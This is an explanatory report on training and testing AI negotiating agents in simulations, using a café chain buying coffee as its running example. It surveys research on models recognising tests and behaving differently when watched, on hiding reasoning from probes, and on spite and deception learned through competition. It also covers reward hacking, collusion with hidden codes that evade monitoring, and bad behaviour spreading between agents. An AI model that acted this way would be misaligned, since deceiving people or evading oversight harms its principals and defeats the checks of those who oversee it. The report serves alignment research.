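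Recordings are less useful when the other side reacts to what the agent does. Suppose the chain's old agent offered $10 and the supplier accepted. If the new agent offers $9 at the same point, the recorded acceptance doesn't answer that offer, and the developer needs a simulated supplier to reply. A recording can therefore provide only the realistic opening of a negotiation.

OpenAI had the same problem with coding agents, whose actions change files and retrieve new information. Its researchers used a language model to simulate the results of those actions, then trained a second model to distinguish simulated runs from real ones. The second model was right 88.4% of the time when the simulator had no extra information, compared with 50% for guessing. Information that helped the simulator included the original run, the state of the files at the time, and a database of earlier actions and results.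 A café chain could likewise give its simulated supplier the full record of the original deal, along with other negotiations by the same supplier.

Recordings also become less useful as they age, much as DiGiovanni expected of data on rivals' agents. OpenAI tried to predict current misbehaviour from WildChat, a public collection of conversations gathered two to three years earlier. The predictions were still useful, but worst for technical and agentic failures, where usage had changed the most.

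### Filters and matched interfaces

A model that can tell simulated runs from real ones could also serve as a filter. If it removed 90% of the marked negotiations in the opening example and kept all the unmarked ones, 9.5 marked and 5 unmarked negotiations would remain out of every 100. The share that looks like deployment would rise from 5% to about 34%, but the developer would discard 85.5% of the simulations. The filter may also remove accurate simulations of rare events, such as a harvest failure that happens once in ten years, because they look unusual.

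A filter removes only the signs it can detect, and a more capable trainee may notice others. Kovařík and colleagues compare this to antivirus companies setting up decoy computers, virus writers making viruses that avoid them, and the companies building better decoys in response. More capable AI will help developers write realistic scenarios, but it will also help agents see through them, and nobody knows which ability will grow faster. AISI's experience with GPT-6 Astra isn't reassuring, since Järviniemi and colleagues left the model out of their main analysis of the replays because it recognised the simulation too often.

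The developer can also make real encounters look more like simulated ones. Kovařík and colleagues mention limiting the inputs a system can receive in deployment so that they match those in the tests. The café chain could pass every offer, real or simulated, through the same form, with fields for price, quantity and delivery date and no company names or free text. This would remove many signs with little effort, including those that appear only in real encounters. But the agent could no longer read a supplier's explanation of a late shipment, and the approach wouldn't suit an agent that has to work on the open internet.

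### Measuring recognition inside the network

A model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable measure of what it has recognised. In one of Schoen and Nitishinskaya's tests, where a model could falsify records, reasoning about grading or oversight fell from 54.9% of runs to 2.7% between the end of capability training and release, while misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have acquired better reasons for behaving well, or it may still be considering grading and oversight without writing about them. The researchers are still working on a way to distinguish these explanations. OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what appears in its written reasoning.

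A probe is a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity, so researchers don't have to rely on the model's own account. It can estimate, for example, whether the network is representing the situation as a test. Researchers can only check that a probe works on cases where they already know the answer. Schoen and Nitishinskaya are therefore using models whose outputs still openly express suspicion of a test to validate methods that might work on models whose outputs don't. They warn against rewarding a model for a low reading, because the model may learn to avoid detection while still reasoning about the test. A developer should use probe readings to decide which simulations to improve, but not as part of the reward.

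A probe shows at most that the agent has noticed something, which is harmless if its behavior doesn't change. The café chain can test this directly by running the same negotiation with and without the supplier's order history. If the agent bids $9 in one version and $11 in the other, and the history shouldn't affect the price, the chain has found a sign that changes the agent's behavior. It can then give half of its simulated suppliers an order history and train again. This works only for signs that the chain thinks to vary, so it should also compare the agent's first real negotiations with its simulated ones before giving it larger contracts.

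## Does the training change the agent's own values?

An agent that practises with liars and bullies may get better at handling them or become more like them. Training can change how an agent treats others. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 standard games and found cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso attributes the differences to how the companies trained their models, and finds that these differences shift unpredictably from one version to the next.

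However, a cooperation rate measures an agent's behaviour, not its values. The newest Google models in Affonso's study cooperated as long as the other player could punish them and always defected once it couldn't, which suggests that they had cooperated because it benefited them. A change in values should also show up when the behaviour brings no benefit, or in tasks unlike those used in training.

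### Spite

In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it wants to frustrate other agents' preferences as an end in itself. A roaster's agent would be spiteful if it gave up profit just to see a competitor fail, but not if it undercut the competitor to win a contract. The definition also covers vengefulness and hostility towards a particular group.

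Spite makes agreement harder. Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, explains that such preferences shrink the range of outcomes that an agent prefers to conflict. Suppose the agents for the café chain and the roaster each value a deal at their own firm's gain minus s times the other firm's gain, and value walking away at zero. At a price of p dollars, the chain gains 12 − p and the roaster gains p − 8. The chain's agent then accepts if

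p ≤ (12 + 8s)/(1 + s),

and the roaster's agent accepts if

p ≥ (8 + 12s)/(1 + s).

Without spite (s = 0), any price from $8 to $12 works. With s = 0.5, the range shrinks to $9.33–$10.67, and with s = 1 only $10 works. If s is above 1, the agents never reach a deal, although both firms would profit from one.

Purely competitive training might produce a preference for the opponent to lose points. This is because an agent with that preference behaves the same in a zero-sum game as one that wants points for itself, so training favours neither. Their behaviour differs only in situations where both sides can gain.

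Selecting agents by rank favours spite more directly. Suppose one move gives an agent and its opponent 5 points each, and another gives the agent 3 and the opponent 1. An agent that trains on its own points chooses the first move. If only the higher scorer survives, the second move is better, because it lowers the agent's score by 2 points but the opponent's by 4. Clifton compares this with the evolutionary pressures that may have produced spite. People can react to competition in a similar way. Cason, Riedl and colleagues varied the scale of competition in a laboratory experiment and found that people behaved more hurtfully towards strangers when competition was local (*Local competition promotes hurtful behaviour towards unknown others*).

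Macé and colleagues describe other causes of spite that could affect mixed-motive training. Spite can work as a threat. If suppliers know that the chain's agent would rather wreck a deal than accept an unfair price, they may offer a better one. Training may also never correct an excessive punishment. Suppose every agent in a pool cooperates because the others would punish a single defection forever. Nobody defects, so no agent ever carries out the punishment or loses anything by doing so, and training doesn't soften it. After release, one late delivery could set off permanent retaliation.

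Even a method designed to produce cooperation needs to be checked for changes to the agent's values. The learning rule that Piche and colleagues used reinforces actions that hurt the other agent when the trainee has been doing badly. That can teach useful deterrence, but it might also teach revenge. A developer could test for revenge by giving the agent a chance to retaliate when doing so would deter no one. Suppose a supplier that once cheated the chain is closing down, and the chain's agent can secretly spend $100 to cost it $500. An agent that does this probably values the harm itself. Macé and colleagues say that researchers still need good tests to separate spite from justified punishment.

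In 2024, Finnveden suggested an experiment on where spite comes from, comparing models trained only on zero-sum games with models also trained on cooperative or mixed-motive ones. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) mentions a closely related project, which investigated whether models become spiteful through reinforcement learning on constant-sum games, where the players' points always add up to the same total. The organisation had not yet published the work, and no result seems to have appeared since.

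The comparison should be feasible. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024) used one game with cooperative, semi-competitive and zero-sum rewards, though it measured the models' scores, not their spite. Researchers already train language models on zero-sum games for other reasons, such as to improve their reasoning, as in *SPIRAL* (2025).

Spite is a plausible danger, but there is no direct evidence yet that competitive training causes it in language models. Some precautions are easy to take. Macé and colleagues suggest scoring agents on their own results rather than their rank against others, giving them some reward for benefiting others, and replacing zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills. Simulated coffee negotiations already avoid the zero-sum problem because both firms can gain. Safety training that pits an attacker against a defender is more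 likely to have this problem.

An agent known to lack spite may get worse offers, which is a possible drawback of removing it. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small because other agents often can't tell how spiteful an agent is. They are less sure that developers can influence spite at all in a system whose alignment has failed. If an agent's early motives become lasting goals, the games it plays early in training could matter most.

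### Copying successful co-players

Khan and Kirk describe a danger that could arise even without further training. They consider a nearly aligned agent, whose values contain a small error. They assume that it works among agents with other values, learns by copying those that do well, and can't reliably tell a well-aligned agent from one that only appears to be.

In Khan and Kirk's example, an agent meets another that produces more energy but damages the environment. The other agent's behaviour looks close enough to its own to be acceptable, so the first agent copies it, which shifts what it regards as acceptable. The other agent can then copy the first and shift too, and this can repeat until both are dangerously misaligned, even though neither agent's weights have changed. Khan and Kirk find this plausible because a prompt alone can turn a helpful language model toxic.

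Small steps can quickly add up to a large change. Suppose the café chain's agent pays suppliers after 30 days and accepts any payment term within 5 days of its current one. A rival buyer's agent does better by paying after 35 days, so the chain's agent copies it. The rival moves to 40 days, and the chain's agent follows again. After ten steps, the chain's agent pays after 80 days, although each step added only 5.

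The drift continues only because the agent compares each new practice with its latest one. If it compared each one with the original 30 days, the drift would stop at 35. Khan and Kirk imagine inspectors who check the agent every day, and they would catch the drift if they kept the original standard. Keeping that standard is easy for payment dates but harder for honesty or fairness, because nobody can measure those in days.

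It isn't clear that success makes an example influential. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* reports an experiment in which participants heard that either the majority or the highest earner had behaved spitefully, neutrally or altruistically. They were less altruistic after hearing about spite than after hearing about altruism, but the highest earner's example had no more effect than the majority's.

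The most detailed evidence for language models comes from an experiment on spreading good behaviour. *You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) placed agents fine-tuned to cooperate among untrained ones. The agents played the Red-Black Game, a ten-round prisoner's dilemma between two teams of five. In each round, team members speak in turn and then vote on whether to cooperate. Each team gains 3 points if both cooperate and loses 3 if both defect. If only one defects, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. Three rounds count for three, five and ten times as much, which makes defecting more tempting.

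To make the cooperative agent, the researchers had a larger model, Kimi-K2, play 10,000 simulated games. They kept examples in which it cooperated and gave principled reasons, whatever its opponent did, and removed those that argued for retaliation. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on the remaining examples, so it learned both to cooperate and to argue for cooperation.

Placing one such agent with four untrained teammates raised cooperation from 24.8% to 62.2% in scenarios not used in the fine-tuning. *Alignment Propagation* (Zheng, Hsing and colleagues), an earlier version of the study, reported almost the same figures. Five agents that were instead fine-tuned on general reasoning cooperated only 31% of the time, so the content of the training mattered.

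The researchers also tried letting the fine-tuned agents state their vote but not argue for it:

| Fine-tuned agents in a team of five | Cooperation when they could argue | Cooperation when they could only state their vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 38% |
| 2 | 82% | 44% |
| 3 | 89% | 50% |
| 4 | 98% | 50% |

Hsing and colleagues conclude that cooperation spreads by persuasion, but persuading teammates can't explain the whole drop in cooperation when the fine-tuned agents couldn't argue. Cooperation fell to 50% even with four fine-tuned agents, who could outvote the fifth member without persuading it.

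Bad behaviour spread in the same way. The researchers fine-tuned another agent to argue for defection and placed it among untrained Llama models, whose cooperation fell from 62% to 13%. They also cite earlier work in which jailbreaks (inputs that get around a model's safeguards) and poisoned memories spread from agent to agent.

Some of the influence remained after the agents that caused it were gone. When Hsing and colleagues replaced three fine-tuned agents with untrained ones, cooperation fell from 100% to 82.5%, still far above the level of teams that had never included a fine-tuned agent. However, the new team could see the previous round's result, so it may just have been responding to a cooperative history. The researchers acknowledge that they can't distinguish this from a lasting change in the agents.

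The fine-tuned agents had less influence when agents met in pairs. In Sugarscape, a simulation in which 100 agents have to trade sugar and spice to survive, the fine-tuned agents traded well with neutral ones. But neutral agents traded much better with each other only when half the population was fine-tuned, and only late in the simulation. The success rate of trades between neutral agents was then 55.3%, compared with 17.9% when no agents were fine-tuned. When a fifth of the population was fine-tuned, the rate was 9.7%.

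These results support Khan and Kirk's claim that behaviour can spread without a change to the weights. They don't show agents copying a more successful co-player, because the spread depended largely on speeches to teammates who shared a score. The café chain's agent meets suppliers one at a time and has reason to distrust their arguments. It would be more at risk of picking up other agents' behaviour if several buyers' agents planned their purchases together.

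The developer can also undo this kind of drift by clearing the agent's memory, since the weights are unchanged. Training with badly behaved co-players does change the weights, but the developer controls the reward during training. The chain could train its agent alongside simulated rival buyers that profit by cheating suppliers, and penalise the agent for copying them. If it left these rivals out, the agent would not see a buyer profit by cheating until after release, and would have had no practice in resisting the example.

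### Competition for customers

Competition can make an agent less honest even if it never meets an agent with different values. Khan and Kirk warn that competing for customers, data or profit changes what training rewards. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested this with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, which wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts.

For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two texts. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of twenty people with different personas, who each commented on both texts and chose one. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the text that the majority preferred. In one version, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. The table gives results for that version on products, candidates and stories that weren't included in the training. GPT-4o judged which texts were harmful.

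| Task and harm | Model | Contests won against its untrained version | Harmful texts before training | Harmful texts after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales: misrepresentation | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections: disinformation | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
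| Social media: disinformation | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou measured five kinds of harm with two models and two training methods, and harm rose in 18 of the 20 combinations, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The gains in persuasion also carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitch in 56.2% of 925 comparisons.

The study's headline figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, refers to the share of Qwen's social media posts that contained it, which rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Deception also didn't always increase with success. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate but won hardly any more contests, and Llama's posts became more popular while containing less disinformation.

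The likely cause is the reward, because the audience could prefer a false claim and nothing in training penalised making one. Similarly, Piche and colleagues' ordinary training made models greedy even though they practised only with copies of themselves. Keeping differently aligned agents out of training therefore doesn't protect an agent's values if the reward favours greed or lies.

Better simulated co-players could make lying unprofitable. Suppose a false claim raises the chance of a $40 profit by 5 percentage points. The claim then earns $2 on average. If 5% of simulated customers check the claim and each discovery costs the seller $100, the lie also costs $5 on average, so training will discourage it.

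But an agent may respond by telling lies that are harder to check. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) found this after training Qwen3-4B on games with secret roles. In Werewolves, for example, two hidden werewolves kill a player each night, and each day the players discuss and vote on whom to execute. The model first imitated the moves of winning players and then learned by reinforcement, with a reward for winning. Over the reinforcement stage, the share of hidden players' speeches that stated a known falsehood, which the game's record could disprove, fell from 13% to 7%. The share that cast suspicion on a player the speaker knew to be innocent, which the record could not disprove, rose from 22% to 40%.

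A similar change appeared outside the games, in a test where an assistant has a reason to hide bad news. Outright lies fell from 47% to 31% of conversations, while partial lies, such as evasive answers, rose from 27% to 45%. The combined rate went from 74% to 76%, so the model deceived people about as often as before. This experiment is the closest published one to what Finnveden proposed, but it measures deception rather than spite, and its games also require cooperation within teams.

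In a more encouraging result from He and colleagues, the trained model's skill at catching deceivers carried over to a new opponent better than its skill at deceiving. Against an opponent it had never met, its win rate when finding hidden players rose from 40.8% to 57.2%, while its win rate when hiding stayed at 37.5%.

Bad habits learned in one task don't always turn into generally bad values. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two models that learned to cheat on coding tasks. The models went on to cheat on quite different tasks, but did not develop the extreme, general misbehaviour seen in research on emergent misalignment. Because cheating can spread to other tasks, the café chain should test its agent for dishonesty towards its own staff as well as towards suppliers.

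### Cooperation and collusion

An agent that becomes better at cooperating with other agents may also become better at cooperating with them against people. In the story that gives the prisoner's dilemma its name, two suspects cooperate against the police by both refusing to confess.

Suppose two roasters compete to sell the café chain 1,000 kilos of coffee that costs them $8 a kilo. Each can charge $11 or $12, and the chain buys from the cheaper one or splits its order if the prices are equal. If both charge $12, each earns $2,000. If both charge $11, each earns $1,500. If only one charges $11, it earns $3,000 and the other earns nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which "cooperation" means both roasters charge $12. Compared with both charging $11, they gain a combined $1,000, all of it from the chain. A developer who simulated only the roasters' agents would record the higher price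 as a success. Hsing and colleagues caution that spreading cooperation isn't harmless if the cooperative norm itself is harmful.

Researchers who work on cooperation between AI systems reply that they want to make agents better at cooperating without changing the agents' goals. An agent that is faithful to the café chain has no reason to conspire against it, however good it is at cooperating. But this depends on alignment having worked, and cooperative skill would make a group of misaligned agents more dangerous. Faithful agents can also harm outsiders, as the two roasters' agents do when they overcharge the chain on their principals' behalf.

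Developers can protect outsiders by including them in the simulation and counting their losses in the reward. If developers subtract half of the chain's extra $1,000 from the reward of each roaster's agent, each agent scores $1,500 whether both charge $11 or both charge $12, so they gain nothing by colluding. This protects only the outsiders the developer has thought of, and a company may not want to train its agent to earn less.

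Collusion may also be hard to detect. Khan and Kirk point out that agents that learn to communicate with each other usually develop codes people can't read, and that it is hard even to notice when a new code appears. Agents that negotiate in ordinary language are easier to monitor, although they could still hide signals in it. Training an agent with a varied pool of partners should make a private code less useful, because most partners wouldn't know it. Training it with copies of itself is riskier in this respect, because every partner learns the same code.

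## Would an accurate simulation settle how the agent should act?

Suppose the café chain's simulated suppliers have exactly the goals, skill and information of real ones. The simulation might still not settle how the chain's agent should act, because the same suppliers could behave in several ways, each sensible if buyers behave to match. *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* (Clifton, 2020) treats developers as players in a game, where each developer's move is the agent it releases. The chain's best choice of agent depends on which agent the roaster's developer chooses, and vice versa.

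### Several equilibria

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Clifton would like developers to release agents whose strategies are in equilibrium and produce an outcome all the developers accept as fair. No developer would then have a reason to replace its agent, so the arrangement would hold without outside enforcement. Achieving this is difficult because a game can have many equilibria.

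Suppose the chain and the roaster can organise deliveries in two ways. Under A, the roaster delivers to each café, which is worth $10,000 a month to the chain and $2,000 to the roaster. Under B, the roaster sends everything to one warehouse, which is worth $5,000 a month to each company. If they prepare for different arrangements, no coffee arrives and neither gains anything. The table shows the monthly gains in thousands of dollars, with the chain's first.

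| | Roaster's agent prepares for A | Roaster's agent prepares for B |
|---|---|---|
| Chain's agent prepares for A | 10, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Chain's agent prepares for B | 0, 0 | 5, 5 |

Both A and B are Nash equilibria. The roaster prefers B, but if the chain's agent prepares for A, the roaster gets $2,000 by also preparing for A and nothing by preparing for B.

Suppose each developer trains its agent in its own simulation, where buyers and suppliers learn together. The agents in the chain's simulation settle on A, which has the larger total, and those in the roaster's settle on B, which splits the total equally. Each agent does well in its own simulation. After release, the chain's agent prepares for A and the roaster's for B, and both get zero, even though both simulations were right about what the other firm wants and how capable its agent is.

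Training against exact copies of the finished agents wouldn't necessarily help. If both developers retrain overnight against a copy of the other's agent, the chain's agent switches to B and the roaster's to A, so they fail to coordinate again. If only one developer retrains, the agents coordinate on the other developer's choice. A roaster's agent trained against a perfect simulation of a stubborn buyer learns to accept $2,000. Each developer therefore has an incentive to commit first and let the other adapt.

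Repeated interaction adds equilibria. In an endlessly repeated game, players can sustain almost any split that gives each of them at least what it could guarantee itself alone, by threatening to punish anyone who departs from it. Clifton illustrates this with a lopsided version of Chicken, a game in which each player wants the other to back down. Taking turns gives the players average payoffs of 1.75 and 0.5. To equalise the averages, they would have to play one outcome twelve times for every seven of the other. The player who gets less from taking turns might demand even more than an equal average, because it can hurt the other player more than the other can hurt it.

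### Different ideas of fairness

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, study agents whose developers trained them separately on incompatible principles for choosing among mutually beneficial outcomes. They call this normative disagreement. They express each principle as a welfare function, a formula that scores an outcome for everyone involved. In the delivery example, three standard functions recommend three different things:

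| Welfare function | What it maximises | Recommended arrangement | Average gains of chain and roaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | The sum of the gains | Always A | $10,000 and $2,000 |
| Egalitarian | The smaller gain | Always B | $5,000 and $5,000 |
| Nash | The product of the gains | A one month in three, otherwise B | $6,667 and $4,000 |

These principles are all reasonable, and together they still rule out some demands. For example, no impartial principle would favour gains of 1 and 11 over gains of 15 and 10, because the total is lower, the split is less equal and the worse-off party gets less.

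Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately and then paired them. In the prisoner's dilemma and the coin-collecting game that Foerster and colleagues had used, there is one obvious way to cooperate, and the separately trained agents usually found it. In games with several fair outcomes, pairs did slightly worse when both agents had trained on the same welfare function and much worse when they had trained on different ones. LOLA agents have no explicit welfare function, but separate training runs still settled on different outcomes.

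One of these games puts two coins on a grid. The players must reach the first coin together to collect it, and one of them gains more from it. Only the player whose colour matches the second coin can collect it. Always taking the shared coin gives the highest total, but the split is more equal if the player who gains less sometimes takes the other coin. Agents trained to maximise the total mistook some of this behaviour for cheating and punished it.

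The researchers then tested norm-adaptive agents, which have a list of principles they can follow. When such an agent notices that its partner is following a different principle on the list, it chooses again from the list instead of punishing. It still punishes behaviour that fits none of the principles on the list. The table gives scores in the two-coin game, where 1 is the best possible result under one of the principles and 0 is complete failure.

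| First player's principle | Second player maximises the total | Second player dislikes inequality | Second player accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises the total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Dislikes inequality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Accepts either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

When the two players followed different fixed principles, they scored only 0.12 in one arrangement but 0.92 in the other, probably because only the player who gains less from the shared coin has a reason to take the other coin. In the low-scoring arrangement, making the second player flexible raised the score to 0.69, and making the first player flexible raised it to 0.91.

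These agents were small networks that chose between two principles the researchers had written. They also knew each other's rewards exactly, whereas a real supplier would hide its rewards. But the problem probably isn't limited to small networks, since the language models in Liang and Xu's negotiations already differed in how they tended to split a gain.

### Different starting beliefs

Agents can also fail to agree because they start with different beliefs. A prior is the set of probabilities an agent assigns before it sees any evidence, for example about what another agent wants or can do. The usual definition of equilibrium for games with private information assumes all players share one prior. Clifton sees no reason to expect this of agents from different developers, especially if an agent's "beliefs" are some complicated property of a neural network.

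Clifton's example is a threat that may be a bluff. Suppose the roaster's agent demands an extra $20,000 and threatens to cancel a contract if the chain refuses. Cancelling would cost the chain $50,000 and hurt the roaster too. If the chain's agent believes with probability p that the roaster has bound itself to carry out the threat, it expects refusing to cost p × $50,000 on average. It therefore pays only if p is above 40%. A roaster that can bind itself will do so only if it expects the chain to pay.

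If the roaster's agent thinks that p is 60% when it is really 20%, it binds itself and makes the threat. The chain refuses, and the contract collapses, which is the worst outcome for both. The contract would have survived if they had shared either prior, because the chain would have paid at 60% and the roaster wouldn't have made the threat at 20%.

### Behaviour with more than one explanation

Long observation doesn't always correct a mistaken belief. Clifton (2021) points out in *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* that several combinations of values and beliefs can produce exactly the same behaviour. No amount of data from that setting would then be enough to tell them apart.

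Clifton's example, a game about dividing a sum of money, also applies to the coffee negotiation. The roaster's minimum price is $8 a kilo and the chain's maximum is $12, which leaves $4 a kilo to divide. Over several years, the roaster's agent has refused every price below $8.80 and accepted every price above it. One explanation is that the agent counts accepting an unfair price as a loss of 60 cents and expects a refusal to earn it 20 cents in later deals by building a reputation for toughness. Another is that it counts the unfairness as a loss of 20 cents and expects the reputation to be worth 60. Both add up to 80 cents, so they predict the same decision at every price.

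The explanations lead to different predictions once the two firms negotiate a final deal that nobody else will hear about. Reputation no longer matters, so the agent will accept anything above $8.60 if the first explanation is right and anything above $8.20 if the second is. An offer just over $8.60 earns the chain almost $3.40 for certain, while an offer just over $8.20 earns it almost $3.80, but only if the second explanation is right. The lower offer looks better to a chain whose prior probability for the second explanation is above 3.40/3.80, or about 89%. That chain gets nothing if the first explanation is right, and nothing it saw in years of observation could have changed its prior.

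The same problem affects simulations built from records. Two simulated roasters, one for each explanation, would both match the records perfectly but behave differently in the final deal. A copy of the roaster's actual agent would settle the question, but only if the chain thought to test it in a final deal. Clifton expects the problem to be especially severe among strategic agents, which have beliefs about each other's beliefs and sometimes hide their motives. A roaster, for instance, gains from seeming too proud to take a low price.

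### Predicting opponents and responding to them

In 1993, the economists Kalai and Lehrer proved a theorem that offers some hope that ideal learners could avoid these problems. In an endlessly repeated game, if players always choose the best response to their beliefs, their play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium, provided that each initially gave some positive probability to the strategy the other is actually using. Game theorists call this condition a grain of truth.

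*Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1997) showed that the condition is hard to meet. In many of these games, if the players' beliefs are diverse enough, each player's best response is a strategy its opponent had ruled out. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) generalised the result.

This happens because the best response to a set of strategies is often more sophisticated than anything in the set. The ten-round prisoner's dilemma from the start of the report is a small example, although Nachbar's theorem concerns endless games. Against a pool of cooperators, defectors and tit-for-tat players, the most successful of the three policies defected twice as a probe and then adapted, but no player in the pool probes. If two developers both train on that pool and release probing agents, each agent mistakes the other for a defector, and both defect for all ten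 rounds. They earn 10 points each, while two tit-for-tat players would have earned 30 each.

Adding probers to the pool does not solve the problem, because the enlarged pool still lacks the best response to a prober. That response is to cooperate once, to look like tit-for-tat, and then defect in every later round, which earns 37 points. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes the general difficulty as circular. When an agent adds its opponent's strategy to the possibilities it considers, its own best response can change, which makes the opponent's list of possibilities out of date.

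### Replies to Nachbar

In *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, Norman (2022) replies that players only need to be able to learn optimal play, not every possible strategy. Under this weaker requirement, they can learn to play an equilibrium in an important class of games, including coordination games.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) avoids this circularity by constructing a class that contains every strategy a computer program can carry out, as well as the best responses to beliefs about the class itself. The main obstacle was self-reference. One program can predict another by simulating it, but this fails if the second program's output depends on the first's (*Reflective Oracles*, 2015).

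The construction relies on a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that programs can query to learn how likely another program is to produce a given output. The oracle avoids paradoxes by answering at random in borderline cases. For example, a program might query whether it is more likely to output 1 or 0, then output the other number. If the oracle picks its answer with equal odds, the program outputs each number half the time, so neither answer is wrong.

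Agents with access to the oracle can have a grain of truth about each other. They may still do badly if they also have to learn how their environment works, because they never try actions that they wrongly believe to be disastrous. Leike and colleagues prove that agents end up close to a Nash equilibrium if they use Thompson sampling, which means picking a hypothesis at random, favouring likelier ones, and acting for a while as if it were true. The results are purely theoretical. A computer can approximate the oracle more and more closely, but it can't calculate how close the approximation is.

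The theorem also doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents will reach. In a simple repeated prisoner's dilemma that Leike and colleagues describe, two optimal learners either cooperate forever or end up defecting forever.

Meulemans and colleagues change what counts as a best response. Their agents predict their own actions as well as everyone else's, so each agent treats its own choice as evidence of what similar agents will do. In an embedded equilibrium, each agent makes the best choice by this reasoning. If two identical agents play the prisoner's dilemma once, the only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect, but mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium because each agent expects the other to do whatever it does. Decision theorists disagree about whether this reasoning is rational, since neither agent's choice causes the other's.

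Here, too, the result depends on the prior. In one example, two identical agents play the dilemma over and over, each caring only about the current round and not knowing that the other is a copy. Each begins with a probability α that the other is a copy, and otherwise regards it as a random draw from a set of strategies. Write m for the prior probability that a randomly drawn strategy always defects against a defector. The agents eventually cooperate for good if

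α > m / (1 + m),

and defect forever if not. With m = 0.25, the threshold is 0.2. Agents that start with α = 0.3 defect at first, but every round in which they make the same move is further evidence that they are copies, and in the end they cooperate. Agents that start with α = 0.1 never do.

Meulemans and colleagues argue for a high α because a world with two identical agents is simpler to describe than one with two different agents. That argument is weaker when a café chain's agent meets another company's agent. The theory also requires agents that no computer can run exactly, and it assumes that they all use the same oracle, which guarantees that their predictions of each other are consistent.

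### Agreements, messages and flexible agents

Developers can manage without a general solution if they agree on a convention beforehand, for instance in a shared simulator. Clifton suggests they could at least agree on a bargaining procedure for the highest-stakes encounters. A developer could publicly accept the agreement and then release a tougher agent to take advantage of those that follow it, so Clifton's proposal includes punishments for departing from it. The convention also has to suit unequal parties. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) found that methods that enforce equal rewards can encourage defection in asymmetric social dilemmas. Their agents learned to cooperate faster with a modified method that, among other changes, accounted for how much each agent could earn.

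Agents could also communicate before they act. A single message, such as "preparing for B", could have prevented the failed deliveries. But the chain's agent would rather announce A, and if each agent insists on its favourite, both still get nothing. They could instead choose between A and B by tossing a coin that both can see, which gives average gains of $7,500 and $3,500. Each side then has to trust the other to honour a toss it loses.

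Messages about beliefs are harder to trust. Suppose the chain and the roaster set a common prior for the threat by averaging their stated probabilities. The roaster states 60%. The chain's agent believes 50% but states 10%, which lowers the average from 55% to 35%. That is below the 40% at which the chain would pay, so the roaster no longer gains by making the threat. The roaster has just as much reason to exaggerate. Clifton therefore suggests that developers agree in advance on a formula that derives the probability from evidence both sides can see.

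A developer can build an agent that accepts several conventions, like the norm-adaptive ones, without reaching an agreement with other developers, but a stubborn partner can exploit such an agent. Stastny and colleagues note that an agent willing to follow either of two principles ends up following whichever one its partner insists on. Weis and colleagues' adaptive agents gave in to extortion in much the same way.

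They also show that no agent design can avoid this trade-off. If a chain's agent plays its part in equilibrium A and a roaster's agent plays its part in equilibrium B, the chain can't earn more than $5,000. If it could, a buyer in equilibrium B would gain by switching to the A strategy, so B wouldn't be an equilibrium. By the same argument, the roaster can't earn more than $2,000. An agent that does better than this against many kinds of partner is no longer playing an equilibrium strategy, and others can take advantage of it.

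Whether flexibility is worth this cost depends on the partners. Suppose a share x of buyers insist on A and the rest accept either arrangement. A roaster's agent that insists on B earns an average of 5(1 − x) thousand dollars. A flexible agent earns 2 thousand from each buyer who insists on A and an average of 3.5 thousand from each of the others, if it settles on A and B equally often with them. Its overall average is 2x + 3.5(1 − x) thousand, which is higher if x is above 3/7, or about 43%.

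A realistic simulation can help the roaster estimate x, but x may rise once buyers' developers learn that suppliers give in to stubborn buyers. The roaster can limit its losses by carefully choosing which conventions its agent accepts. If the agent accepts only A and B, a stubborn buyer can hold it to $2,000 but can't get it to accept anything worse.
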